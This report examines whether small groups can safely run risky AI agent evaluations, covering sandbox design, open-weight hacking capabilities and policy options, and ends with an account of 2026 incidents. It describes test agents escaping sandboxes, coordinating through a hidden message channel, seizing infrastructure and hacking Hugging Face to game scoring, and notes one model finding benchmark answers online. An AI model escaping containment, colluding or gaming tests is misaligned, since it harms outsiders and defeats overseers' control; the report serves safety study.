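# Can volunteer and academic groups safely test dangerous AI agents?

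## What a risky agent evaluation is and what it needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and left to take many steps towards a goal. An agent evaluation measures what the agent can do, or what it tends to do when left alone. In most evaluations the agent does something harmless, such as repairing software or filling in a spreadsheet. In a risky agent evaluation it attempts something that would be harmful outside the test. It may try to break into a network, copy itself to another computer or work unsupervised for many hours. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, as do government bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

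Smaller groups can now run them too, because strong models are available to download. A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold much of what the model has learned. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the leading American companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. The developer of an open-weight model posts them publicly, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model in private or change it. ("Open-source" is a stronger term that also requires enough code and information for outsiders to study how the system works.) A student society could therefore run a capable hacking agent over a weekend without asking anyone's permission. To do so without harming outsiders, it would have to supply its own isolation, logging and incident response, because the download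 doesn't include them.

### From prompt to score

An agent evaluation has four parts. The model runs on one machine, or in a company's data centre, and only reads and writes text. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model its task, passes its commands to the sandbox and returns the results. The sandbox is a confined computing environment where those commands run. A scoring rule then turns the outcome into a number.

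Inspect, a free harness that the UK institute publishes, keeps these parts separate. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request, while the model runs elsewhere. So the agent never needs direct access to the machine that controls the test. The separation isn't perfect, and AISI expects that agents may one day try to attack the harness from inside the sandbox.

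Capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from human hacking contests, show how these parts work together. Suppose a tester sets up a practice web server in the sandbox and stores a random string, the flag, in a file there that ordinary visitors cannot read. The harness sends the model a prompt with the server's address, a description of the available tools and an instruction to find the flag. The model writes a command to see what is on the server. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads before writing its next command. This may go on for hundreds of rounds, most of them dead ends, until the agent finds the weakness that the tester planted, opens the file and submits the string. The harness records a pass if the string matches its stored answer. If the agent first uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that models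 read and write, the harness records a fail.

A pass shows only that the agent submitted the right string, which it may have found somewhere other than the practice server. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test sandbox and found a benchmark's answers online. To tell such a pass from a legitimate one, the tester has to read the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, reasoning, commands and results.

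### Offensive tests, autonomy tests and the removal of refusals

Offensive evaluations measure whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in computer systems. Smaller ones test one skill at a time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems for a technically minded novice to problems for a specialist with ten years' experience, and gave each model five attempts per task. Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent could attack a well-guarded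 company.

Autonomy evaluations measure whether an agent could keep operating without people. A tester might ask it to install a working copy of a model on a second machine, obtain computing power or money, or pursue a long project with no one checking in. These evaluations overlap with offensive ones, since an agent trying to copy itself may first have to break out of its environment, and AISI runs some tests in which escaping the sandbox is the task. An offensive task can usually run on a sealed practice network, but acquiring resources involves dealing with an outside world, so the tester must either build a convincing imitation of one or connect the sandbox to the real one.

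In both kinds, testers often remove the model's refusals. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and companies add filters and monitoring around the models they host. These provider safeguards interfere with measurement because when a model declines to write an attack, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. For UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers switched off the system-level safeguards on closed American models to measure their full capabilities. They had little to switch off on Kimi K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Removing refusals makes sense because a criminal would remove them too. But it leaves the agent in the sandbox less restrained than the product the public uses, so the controls around it have to compensate for the missing safeguards.

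### The three requirements

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo of Fujitsu Research give a useful definition of a sandbox that goes beyond the software container. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe a controlled environment with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. They write it as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

U stands for whatever is being tested, E for the model of its surroundings, and C for the inputs the experimenter controls. The other letters directly concern safety. B is the boundary, M is the monitoring, I is the means of intervening, A is the preserved record, and R is the risk that remains despite these measures.

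Isolation, which corresponds to B, means the controls that keep an agent's actions from reaching the host machine, other systems or the internet. If these controls fail, an attack meant for a practice server can hit a real one. AISI groups the controls by what they restrict: the agent's tools, its access to the host, and its access to the network. An instruction to stay inside the sandbox does not count as isolation, because an agent may ignore it. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular.

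Logging covers M and A. The group needs to keep the transcript and an independent record of what the sandbox did, including its network traffic, where the agent cannot alter them. Someone must also review both, preferably during the run. If logging fails, the group first learns of a break-in from the victim and cannot reconstruct what its agent did.

Incident response starts with the ability to stop a run (I) and extends beyond the experiment. It includes stopping a harmful event, preserving the evidence, telling the people affected and fixing the cause. It fails if, for example, an alarm goes off on a Saturday night and nobody with the authority to shut the system down sees it until Monday.

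A group can buy or download much of the isolation and logging. AISI gives away its sandboxing tools and has helped CAISI and two specialist evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, adopt them. Small groups are short of the people that incident response mostly depends on.

### Who the small groups are

"Small group" covers very different organisations, none of which has a large company's security department. The table gives typical cases, but individual groups vary a lot.

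| Group | Staff | Money | Legal backing | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer collective | Part-time members, often in several countries | Donations and free cloud credits | Often none; the group may not be a legal entity | Members' own machines, donated computing time |
| University lab | A supervisor and students who leave after a few years | Research grants | University lawyers, ethics board and insurance | A cluster shared with other departments |
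| Small non-profit | A few paid specialists | Philanthropic grants | A registered body with an outside lawyer | Mostly rented cloud machines |
| Start-up | A few engineers, sometimes with security experience | Investors and clients | A company with client contracts | Rented cloud machines, some of its own |
| Lone individual | One person | Savings | None | A home computer or a rented graphics card |

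Groups differ in which of these advantages they have. A university lab can call on lawyers, but its cluster also holds other people's research, which a hacking agent run there could damage. A hobbyist with a spare offline computer may have better isolation than the lab, but has no colleague to take over if something goes wrong and no institution to respond to the victim. A start-up that tests models for paying clients probably comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but it also has the strongest commercial reason to hurry.

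### What open weights take away

When a group tests a hosted model, the company that serves the model can filter requests, keep its own logs, suspend the account partway through a run, and later repair or withdraw the model. The company can't do any of this when a group runs downloaded weights on its own machines.

The best-known effect of releasing a model's weights is the loss of provider safeguards. AISI points out that monitoring, filtering and banning users all depend on control over access. Anyone who holds the weights can also often undo refusal training easily. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent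 open-weight models.

The missing logs and off switch may matter more for the safety of a test. When another organisation hosts the model, it keeps its own logs, which neither the agent nor a careless tester can delete, and it can end the run. When a group runs the weights locally, it has only its own logs, and only the group can stop the run. The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall it if testers find a dangerous ability, because copies are already on private machines all over the world. The finding can then only help defenders prepare, whereas the developer of a closed model can restrict it the same day.

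Local weights have one safety advantage. A group that serves the model itself can disconnect everything from the internet, while a harness that calls a hosted model needs a connection for the whole run. AISI lists other benefits of open weights, including privacy and the assurance that no provider can change the model between experiments, and notes that some kinds of safety research need the weights themselves. But open weights complicate self-copying tests, because an agent built on an open-weight model could download its own weights from a public website if it had an outside connection and somewhere to store them. An agent built on a closed model would have to steal its weights from a well-guarded company.

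### The hardware problem

Evaluators need hardware that can hold the model's weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest of any open-weight model at that date. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* shows the few lines of code that start the model on one's own machine, but the weights need a lot of space. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome, calculates that they take up about 5.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters at any one moment, which saves computation, but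 the machine still has to keep all 2.8 trillion available.

Data-centre graphics cards commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed weights alone fill 18 cards, more than two eight-card servers can hold. The agent's transcript needs additional memory. Hobbyists don't own this much hardware, and many university labs don't either.

Renting access to a hosted copy is far cheaper. At developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one full-length cyber range run costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company would cost about $12 with the DeepSeek model. But renting brings an outside company back into the test. That company decides what logs and off switch to keep, and the group can no longer unplug the model itself. A group that wants to stay offline will generally have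 to test a smaller model, and its findings will cover only that model.

### How capable the downloadable models are

All this matters more because open-weight models are competent at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on cyber ranges as a closed model almost seven months older. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but that it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

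Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. In their joint assessment that July, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 reached step 17 of the cyber range "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the range once in ten attempts. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about attacking real flaws in a browser component. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved in about half the tasks.

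The autumn releases narrowed that gap somewhat. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and, as Fasano and colleagues report, ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to AsiaOne, the model completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, though this was the firm's best result for an openly available model. Barry places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's index differs from AISI's tests, so the slightly longer lag doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

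Kimi K3.1 Pro followed, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on November 5. Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not advance the capabilities of freely available models. The effect looks small, since Constantin reports that the released version solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the original K3.

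In early December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI has built. AISI cautions that the past lag between closed and open-weight models does not predict whether open-weight models will match closed models' more recent jumps. If a lag of four to seven months does hold, a model with that ability will be free to download in the first half of 2027, and a group building a sandbox now should design it to contain such a model.

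## Three views on who should run these tests

Once a model that strong is free to download, somebody will want to test it. There are three broad views on who should. Academics, volunteers and small non-profits could run the tests. A few well-secured institutions could run them while everyone else stays out. Or small groups could run them if they share facilities, rules and people who respond when something goes wrong.

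These positions are simplified. Much of the published argument about outside testing concerns related questions, such as whether researchers may probe ChatGPT for flaws or whether companies should release model weights at all. Those arguments need adjusting before they apply to a student society testing a hacking agent, and some fail once adjusted.

### Open groups should run the tests themselves

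The case for independent testing predates today's capable agents. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) made it in March 2024. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The 23 researchers, mostly at American universities, complained that the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its system plagiarised. The researchers asked companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith or close their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that month asking for such a safe harbour, according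 to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

Their main reason was that a company shouldn't judge its own product. Longpre and colleagues quote a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and a dozen other civil society groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." Companies do invite outside testers, but they choose whom to invite and can favour people who share the company's outlook.

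*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) offers a practical way to judge independence. The researchers asked who controlled a project's computing power and model access, and whether that party could withdraw them. They also asked whether the team could choose its subject, repeat its tests and publish without anyone's approval or goodwill. By this standard, a lab that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines is about as independent as a tester can be, since Moonshot has no way to stop it. Longpre's group had noticed the same thing about Meta's Llama 2, which was popular with researchers because they could attack it locally without losing an account. (Meta's terms let it revoke the right to use the model, but that doesn't make the downloaded copy stop working.)

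Independence is a reason to have outside testers, though not necessarily small ones, since AISI doesn't depend on Moonshot either. Small groups add something only if the bigger bodies are too few, too alike or have loyalties of their own, and there is some truth in each of these. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that AISI assessed 30 models in two years. It also notes that CAISI's mandate shifted to national security in 2025 and now includes looking for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. A Chinese developer could reasonably doubt CAISI's neutrality. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators as struggling with both the pace of development and soaring computing costs. Extra testers are worth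 more when the existing ones are this busy, although small groups face the same costs with less money.

*The California Report* counts diversity among the strengths of outside evaluation, because developers' staff often differ in location and background from the people AI harms most. Outside researchers have found, for example, that speakers of less common languages could get around some models' safeguards. The benefit of diversity is less clear in a hacking test, where the practice network is the same whoever runs it. It would have to come from groups thinking of tests that nobody at AISI had thought of.

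Reproducibility is a better argument for open weights in particular. Longpre's group called companies' reports on their internal red teaming largely irreproducible, and pointed out that rigorous research needs a model that stays the same, while a hosted model may change. The problem persists, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls evaluation methodologically immature and often opaque. With open weights, a second group can download the same model and run the test again. Agent tests need repeating more than most, because the results vary so much from run to run. A group that made only three attempts at AISI's imitation corporate network would probably have missed Kimi K3's one success in ten.

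But reproducing a hacking test means running the hacking agent again, and every run is another chance of an accident. If the original group publishes its harness, scoring rule and transcripts, others can look for mistakes without a rerun, such as credit given for a flag that the agent found online. The group may have to remove working attacks before publishing. Others would still need a rerun to tell whether the result was a fluke.

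Another argument is that attackers already have the model. Longpre's group warned that rules discourage honest researchers from investigating flaws that malicious ones exploit. This problem is worse for downloadable models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that open weights give a wide range of people abilities that only highly skilled attackers used to have. Nobody can stop criminals from running their own tests, so if honest groups abstain, criminals may learn what a model can do before defenders do.

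This is a good argument against secrecy. Revealing a capability does less harm when the model's weights are public, because anyone with the hardware can measure the same thing, so there is little point in confining the result to a few institutions. But public weights do not reduce the harm an agent can do if it escapes from a test. Suppose a student society's agent gets out and deletes a clinic's appointment records. The fact that criminals could have run the same model does not help the clinic, and if criminals attack it too, it has two attacks to recover from.

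Much of the American technology industry has made a related argument on behalf of defenders. By Microsoft's count, more than 270 companies and organisations have signed its open letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after their release or easily trace modified versions. But they argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also think closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that AI safety "may depend on giving more people the ability to test" and strengthen models.

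Some of the signatories have an obvious commercial interest. Shepard (2026) observes in Fortune that wider adoption of open-weight models could increase chip sales for firms such as Nvidia. But Mozilla also signed, as did EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that grew out of a volunteer collective. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, signed too. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that three days before the letter's date, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

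Protecting a network and measuring a dangerous ability are different jobs, which weakens the defenders' argument. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators who test a model's safety and security, and for defenders who use models in their work. A hospital's security team that uses an open-weight model on the hospital's servers has the owner's permission, and it has no reason to find out whether the model can copy itself. The team's needs are a reason to release weights, but they have little bearing on whether volunteers should run autonomy tests.

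Neither Longpre's group nor the letter's signatories argue that small groups should run risky agent evaluations without oversight. The letter is mostly about economics and competition, and Longpre's group attached conditions to the safe harbour. Researchers must test only agreed systems, avoid disrupting anything or destroying data, and stop immediately if they reach other people's private data. These conditions assume that the researcher decides what happens next. When an agent decides instead, a researcher acting in good faith can end up breaking all of them by leaving it to run overnight.

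### A few secure institutions should run them

In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, points out that AI systems under evaluation can harm "organisations that neither train, evaluate nor host the model". This happened to Hugging Face in July. According to Booth, it reported the attack to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Volunteers who join a risky project have accepted some risk, but a hospital harmed by a test has not, and testers can't get consent in advance from everyone who might be harmed.

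This objection applies to testers of every size. OpenAI didn't have Hugging Face's consent either. A large institution can mostly offer the victim help afterwards, because it has people who can trace the attack, admit to it and pay for the damage. OpenAI disclosed its part five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. If a hobbyist's agent had done it, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible. So the lack of consent is a good reason to insist that testers be traceable and able to make amends, which would exclude an anonymous hobbyist but not necessarily a university.

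The risk also grows with the number of groups running dangerous tests, because one careless group is enough to cause a disaster. Hurel and colleagues recall that in February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had approved, and the whole model, including its weights, still leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Some invented figures show how the argument works. Suppose every organisation that runs risky tests has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, independently of the others. With n organisations, the chance of at least one accident in a year is

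1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

This comes to about 5% for five organisations and about 87% for 200.

However, the calculation assumes that a student society is as likely to have an accident in a given year as OpenAI, which runs far more tests. Counting runs is probably fairer. If five institutions make 1,000 risky runs each per year, they make 5,000 in total, while 200 small groups making five each add only 1,000. The small groups would have to be five times as accident-prone per run to cause as many accidents. They may well be, since they have no security department. But they also test weaker models, because the strongest ones are unreleased or too big for their hardware. Nobody knows the real figures. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the evidence doesn't yield a single estimate of the risk, because the studies measure different tasks under different assumptions.

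Sandboxes may also fail to keep up with the agents inside them. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of the independent testing organisation Palisade Research, as saying after the OpenAI incident that "we don't know how to reliably control these models". Ladish thinks the models understood that OpenAI didn't want them to break out, and broke out anyway. The article also mentions that in March developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba caught a model trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without authorisation.

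Lu explains why testing an agent can strain a container more than testing ordinary software does. When a conventional program fails a test, a person has to change it before the next attempt, but an agent can plan again, write itself a new tool or look somewhere else within the same run. The harness usually specifies a goal but not how to reach it. With enough retries, the test becomes a search for any route to the goal, and some routes may lead out of the sandbox. A newly trained model may also have abilities that nobody expected.

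Lu doesn't think this is hopeless. A network control can block the public internet whatever the agent is planning, and checking one safety condition is often easier than solving the agent's task, though Lu concedes that this isn't true of every safety property. Small groups also have an advantage over big laboratories. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, other people have already tested comparable agents and found some of the problems, while a laboratory with a brand-new model gets no such warning. The advantage shrinks if a group retrains the model or gives it better tools, because nobody has tested quite that agent before.

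Escapes from professionals' own tests weaken the case for leaving risky tests to them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, report that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal tests and hacked companies. Money and security staff are evidently not enough to prevent escapes. These incidents don't show that small groups do just as well, though. A group with poor logs might never learn of an escape, so a lack of reported accidents among small groups is weak evidence that there were none.

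The RUSI report by Hurel's group comes closest to a worked-out scheme for restricted testing. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the work. The report lists seven security risks of giving outsiders access to a model, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the agreed period, and rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The proposed controls include screening staff, using hardware security keys and assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. A volunteer collective would struggle to meet them. Yet Hurel's group say that outside access requires "not a blanket restriction but a shared, risk-informed framework", and they repeat other researchers' warning that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

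The scheme covers only closed models, and it addresses people who abuse or mishandle their access, not models that misbehave on their own. It therefore only partly suits open-weight models. Hurel's group rate the power to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and everyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has that power. Theft of the model no longer matters, because Moonshot gives it away. The basic advice about passwords, leaked findings and forgotten accounts still applies, because an intruder with a group's credentials could take over a sandbox that already contains a working attack agent.

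Licensing would be another way to limit who runs these tests. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends that national authorities certify or accredit outside evaluators. How restrictive this would be depends on the standard, which a university lab might meet but a lone individual might not.

Lu wants poorly resourced organisations to be able to test, Hurel's group want more outside evaluation, and a strict rule might exclude Ladish's own organisation, so none of this is a call to shut small groups out. A ban would also be hard to enforce once the weights are public. Careful groups would probably obey it, but careless ones, which pose more risk, might not. Universities, funders and cloud companies could still set conditions for the people who depend on them, which would reach most academics but few hobbyists.

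### Small groups can run them together

If small groups mainly lack staff and equipment, they could pool what they have. Lu argues that organisations and countries with limited resources should be able to test safely without building an evaluation environment from scratch. Teams that use the same environment would share what they learn about how well its controls and monitoring perform, so a new team would check only what differs in its own test. This would help small groups because they can install a free sandbox fairly easily but have trouble showing that it will contain an agent.

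Longpre's group had suggested that companies share responsibility by letting trusted universities and non-profits decide which researchers get access to hosted models. Each partner would answer for any misuse under its own access keys. The group proposed starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and other resources, and with non-profits such as AI2, EleutherAI and MLCommons. The University of Michigan had set a precedent by acting as the intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Open-weight models need no access keys, so a host would have to control something else that testers want, such as graphics cards or a ready-made cyber range.

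People who otherwise want different things propose similar ideas. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* proposes a "decentralized but cooperative platform" with standard access protocols, evaluation pipelines and safeguards for sharing data. Hurel's group want common rules for reporting incidents. Even the signatories of the open-weights letter ask policymakers to give researchers more computing power and invest in shared evaluation frameworks.

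The best reason for small groups to share testing may be the need to have someone on call at all times. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time workers, before allowing for holidays and illness. Few small groups have four people who could shut down a runaway agent and preserve the evidence, but ten groups with one such person each could cover the week between them.

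None of the proposals goes quite this far. Hurel's group call for developers and evaluators to talk more about incident response. Lu's design includes a coordinated shutdown, which stops the agent and any work it has delegated or scheduled. But Lu notes that a shutdown can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system. Somebody still has to phone that organisation, and it isn't obvious who would do so for a collective that has members in six countries and isn't a legal entity.

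Sharing also takes away some of the independence that made small groups attractive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* asked whether either a provider or a lead institution could withdraw a team's access. A host that is responsible for its users' accidents has a reason to turn away the riskiest tests, which most need a good facility. Longpre's group saw a similar danger in their own proposal, since companies might pick only a few partners and leave out the more critical ones. Having several hosts with different funders would reduce the problem at some expense.

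If ten groups use the same sandbox, a hole in it endangers all their tests instead of just one group's. But someone has to find and repair the hole only once, and ten groups together can better afford a specialist to look for it. On balance this probably favours sharing, at least for groups with no security specialist of their own. However, the evidence about a control may stop applying when a team changes the set-up, and Lu leaves the question of when teams can rely on each other's findings to future research.

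Finally, a shared facility protects outsiders only from the groups that use it. A hobbyist who finds applying too much trouble can run a smaller model at home. The facility therefore has to be more convenient than testing alone or offer something people can't get alone, most obviously hardware for the largest models.

### Where the disagreement turns on facts

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a tester may impose on strangers for the sake of public knowledge. Evidence won't settle that. But much of the rest depends on questions that have answers, or at least partial ones:

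1. Why did agent tests fail at well-funded organisations in 2026? If the causes were ordinary mistakes, a careful small group could avoid them. If agents defeated good controls, small groups shouldn't expect to do better.
2. Can a small group contain a capable agent with the tools and hardware it can afford? The case for restriction is much weaker if a sealed network and free software are enough.
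3. Would the group notice an escape in time to stop it? Good containment is less reassuring if nobody would know when it had failed.
4. Who responds, and who pays, when a test harms an outsider? A victim who can find the tester and recover the loss has less reason to object to small groups as such.
5. What have volunteer and academic groups actually done? A record of careful tests and useful findings would count in their favour, provided that they kept logs good enough to reveal an accident.
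6. Did earlier open security research do more good than harm? The signatories of the open-weights letter rely on the history of open-source software, but people could inspect and repair that software, and it didn't choose its own next step.
7. Can small groups get into shared facilities, and on what terms? If the waiting list is long or the host vetoes awkward tests, people will go on testing at home.

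## What failed in agent tests at OpenAI, Anthropic's partner and the UK institute

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people or organisations during a hacking test. Nobody had told the agents to do this; they were trying to pass the tests. The agents could reach the internet in every case, but only AISI had intended this. Most of the details come from the four organisations that disclosed the incidents.

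### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident involved ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, and on a more capable research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off its provider safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

OpenAI did not intend the agents to have direct internet access. But agents often need to install free software packages, so OpenAI ran a service inside its own network that fetched packages and passed them to the sandboxes. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described this setup as "a highly isolated environment". Yet the sandboxes could reach the service, which could reach the internet. Agents could also store text on the service, so agents in separate test runs could exchange messages.

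The trouble started well before the attack. OpenAI's August technical report describes an agent in May that couldn't get a file it needed for a training task. It left a note on the package service asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access, but the service stayed up.

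On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the service. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service to pass messages, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. The run continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use crashed the service on July 4. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over the service. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt copy with tighter restrictions. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message exchange or why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

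Agents were on the internet again minutes after midnight UTC on July 8. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were misusing the old service, which may be why the model's agents found a new way to pass messages so quickly. On July 9, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of them from reaching the internet directly, so it went through the package service, using a flaw unknown to the service's developer.

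From July 11 to 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that handle its datasets, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data, including a file from a user's account. Along the way they used four outsiders' accounts on other services and an exposed copy of CyberGym, another hacking benchmark.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on July 16, reports that its automated monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The company closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents were responsible. It first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards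 blocked the attack data, so it completed the analysis on its own hardware with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried about whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI learned of its part only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. On July 19 its monitoring flagged odd activity in its internal systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By then agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, which are passwords and keys to other systems. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The Decoder counted at least a week between the first problem behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. The gap was nearly eight weeks when measured from the first escape to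 the internet in May.

The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, and each time OpenAI had people available to investigate. The people on call on June 27 had most of the relevant facts but misjudged them, and it isn't obvious that a bigger security team would have judged better. One of OpenAI's new rules addresses this kind of misjudgment. When an alert pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A group of any size could adopt that rule without spending money.

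The other remedies cost more. OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. It is building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once. It has also extended a system in which another model checks agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that this system would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

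### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message exchange and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to work for days.

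The agents mostly did this because their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked through the flaw that the task specifies. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. When an agent had an unsolvable task and plenty of budget left, it looked for another way to score. It tried the package service, found the other agents there and joined in.

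Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, rather than to get the test solutions, which was the motive OpenAI had given in July. Many agents could already produce the right flag, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject it because they had got it improperly. Their instructions had made clear that only the intended flaw counted, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. During the main phase, over 90% of the agents active on the exchange joined the attack anyway.

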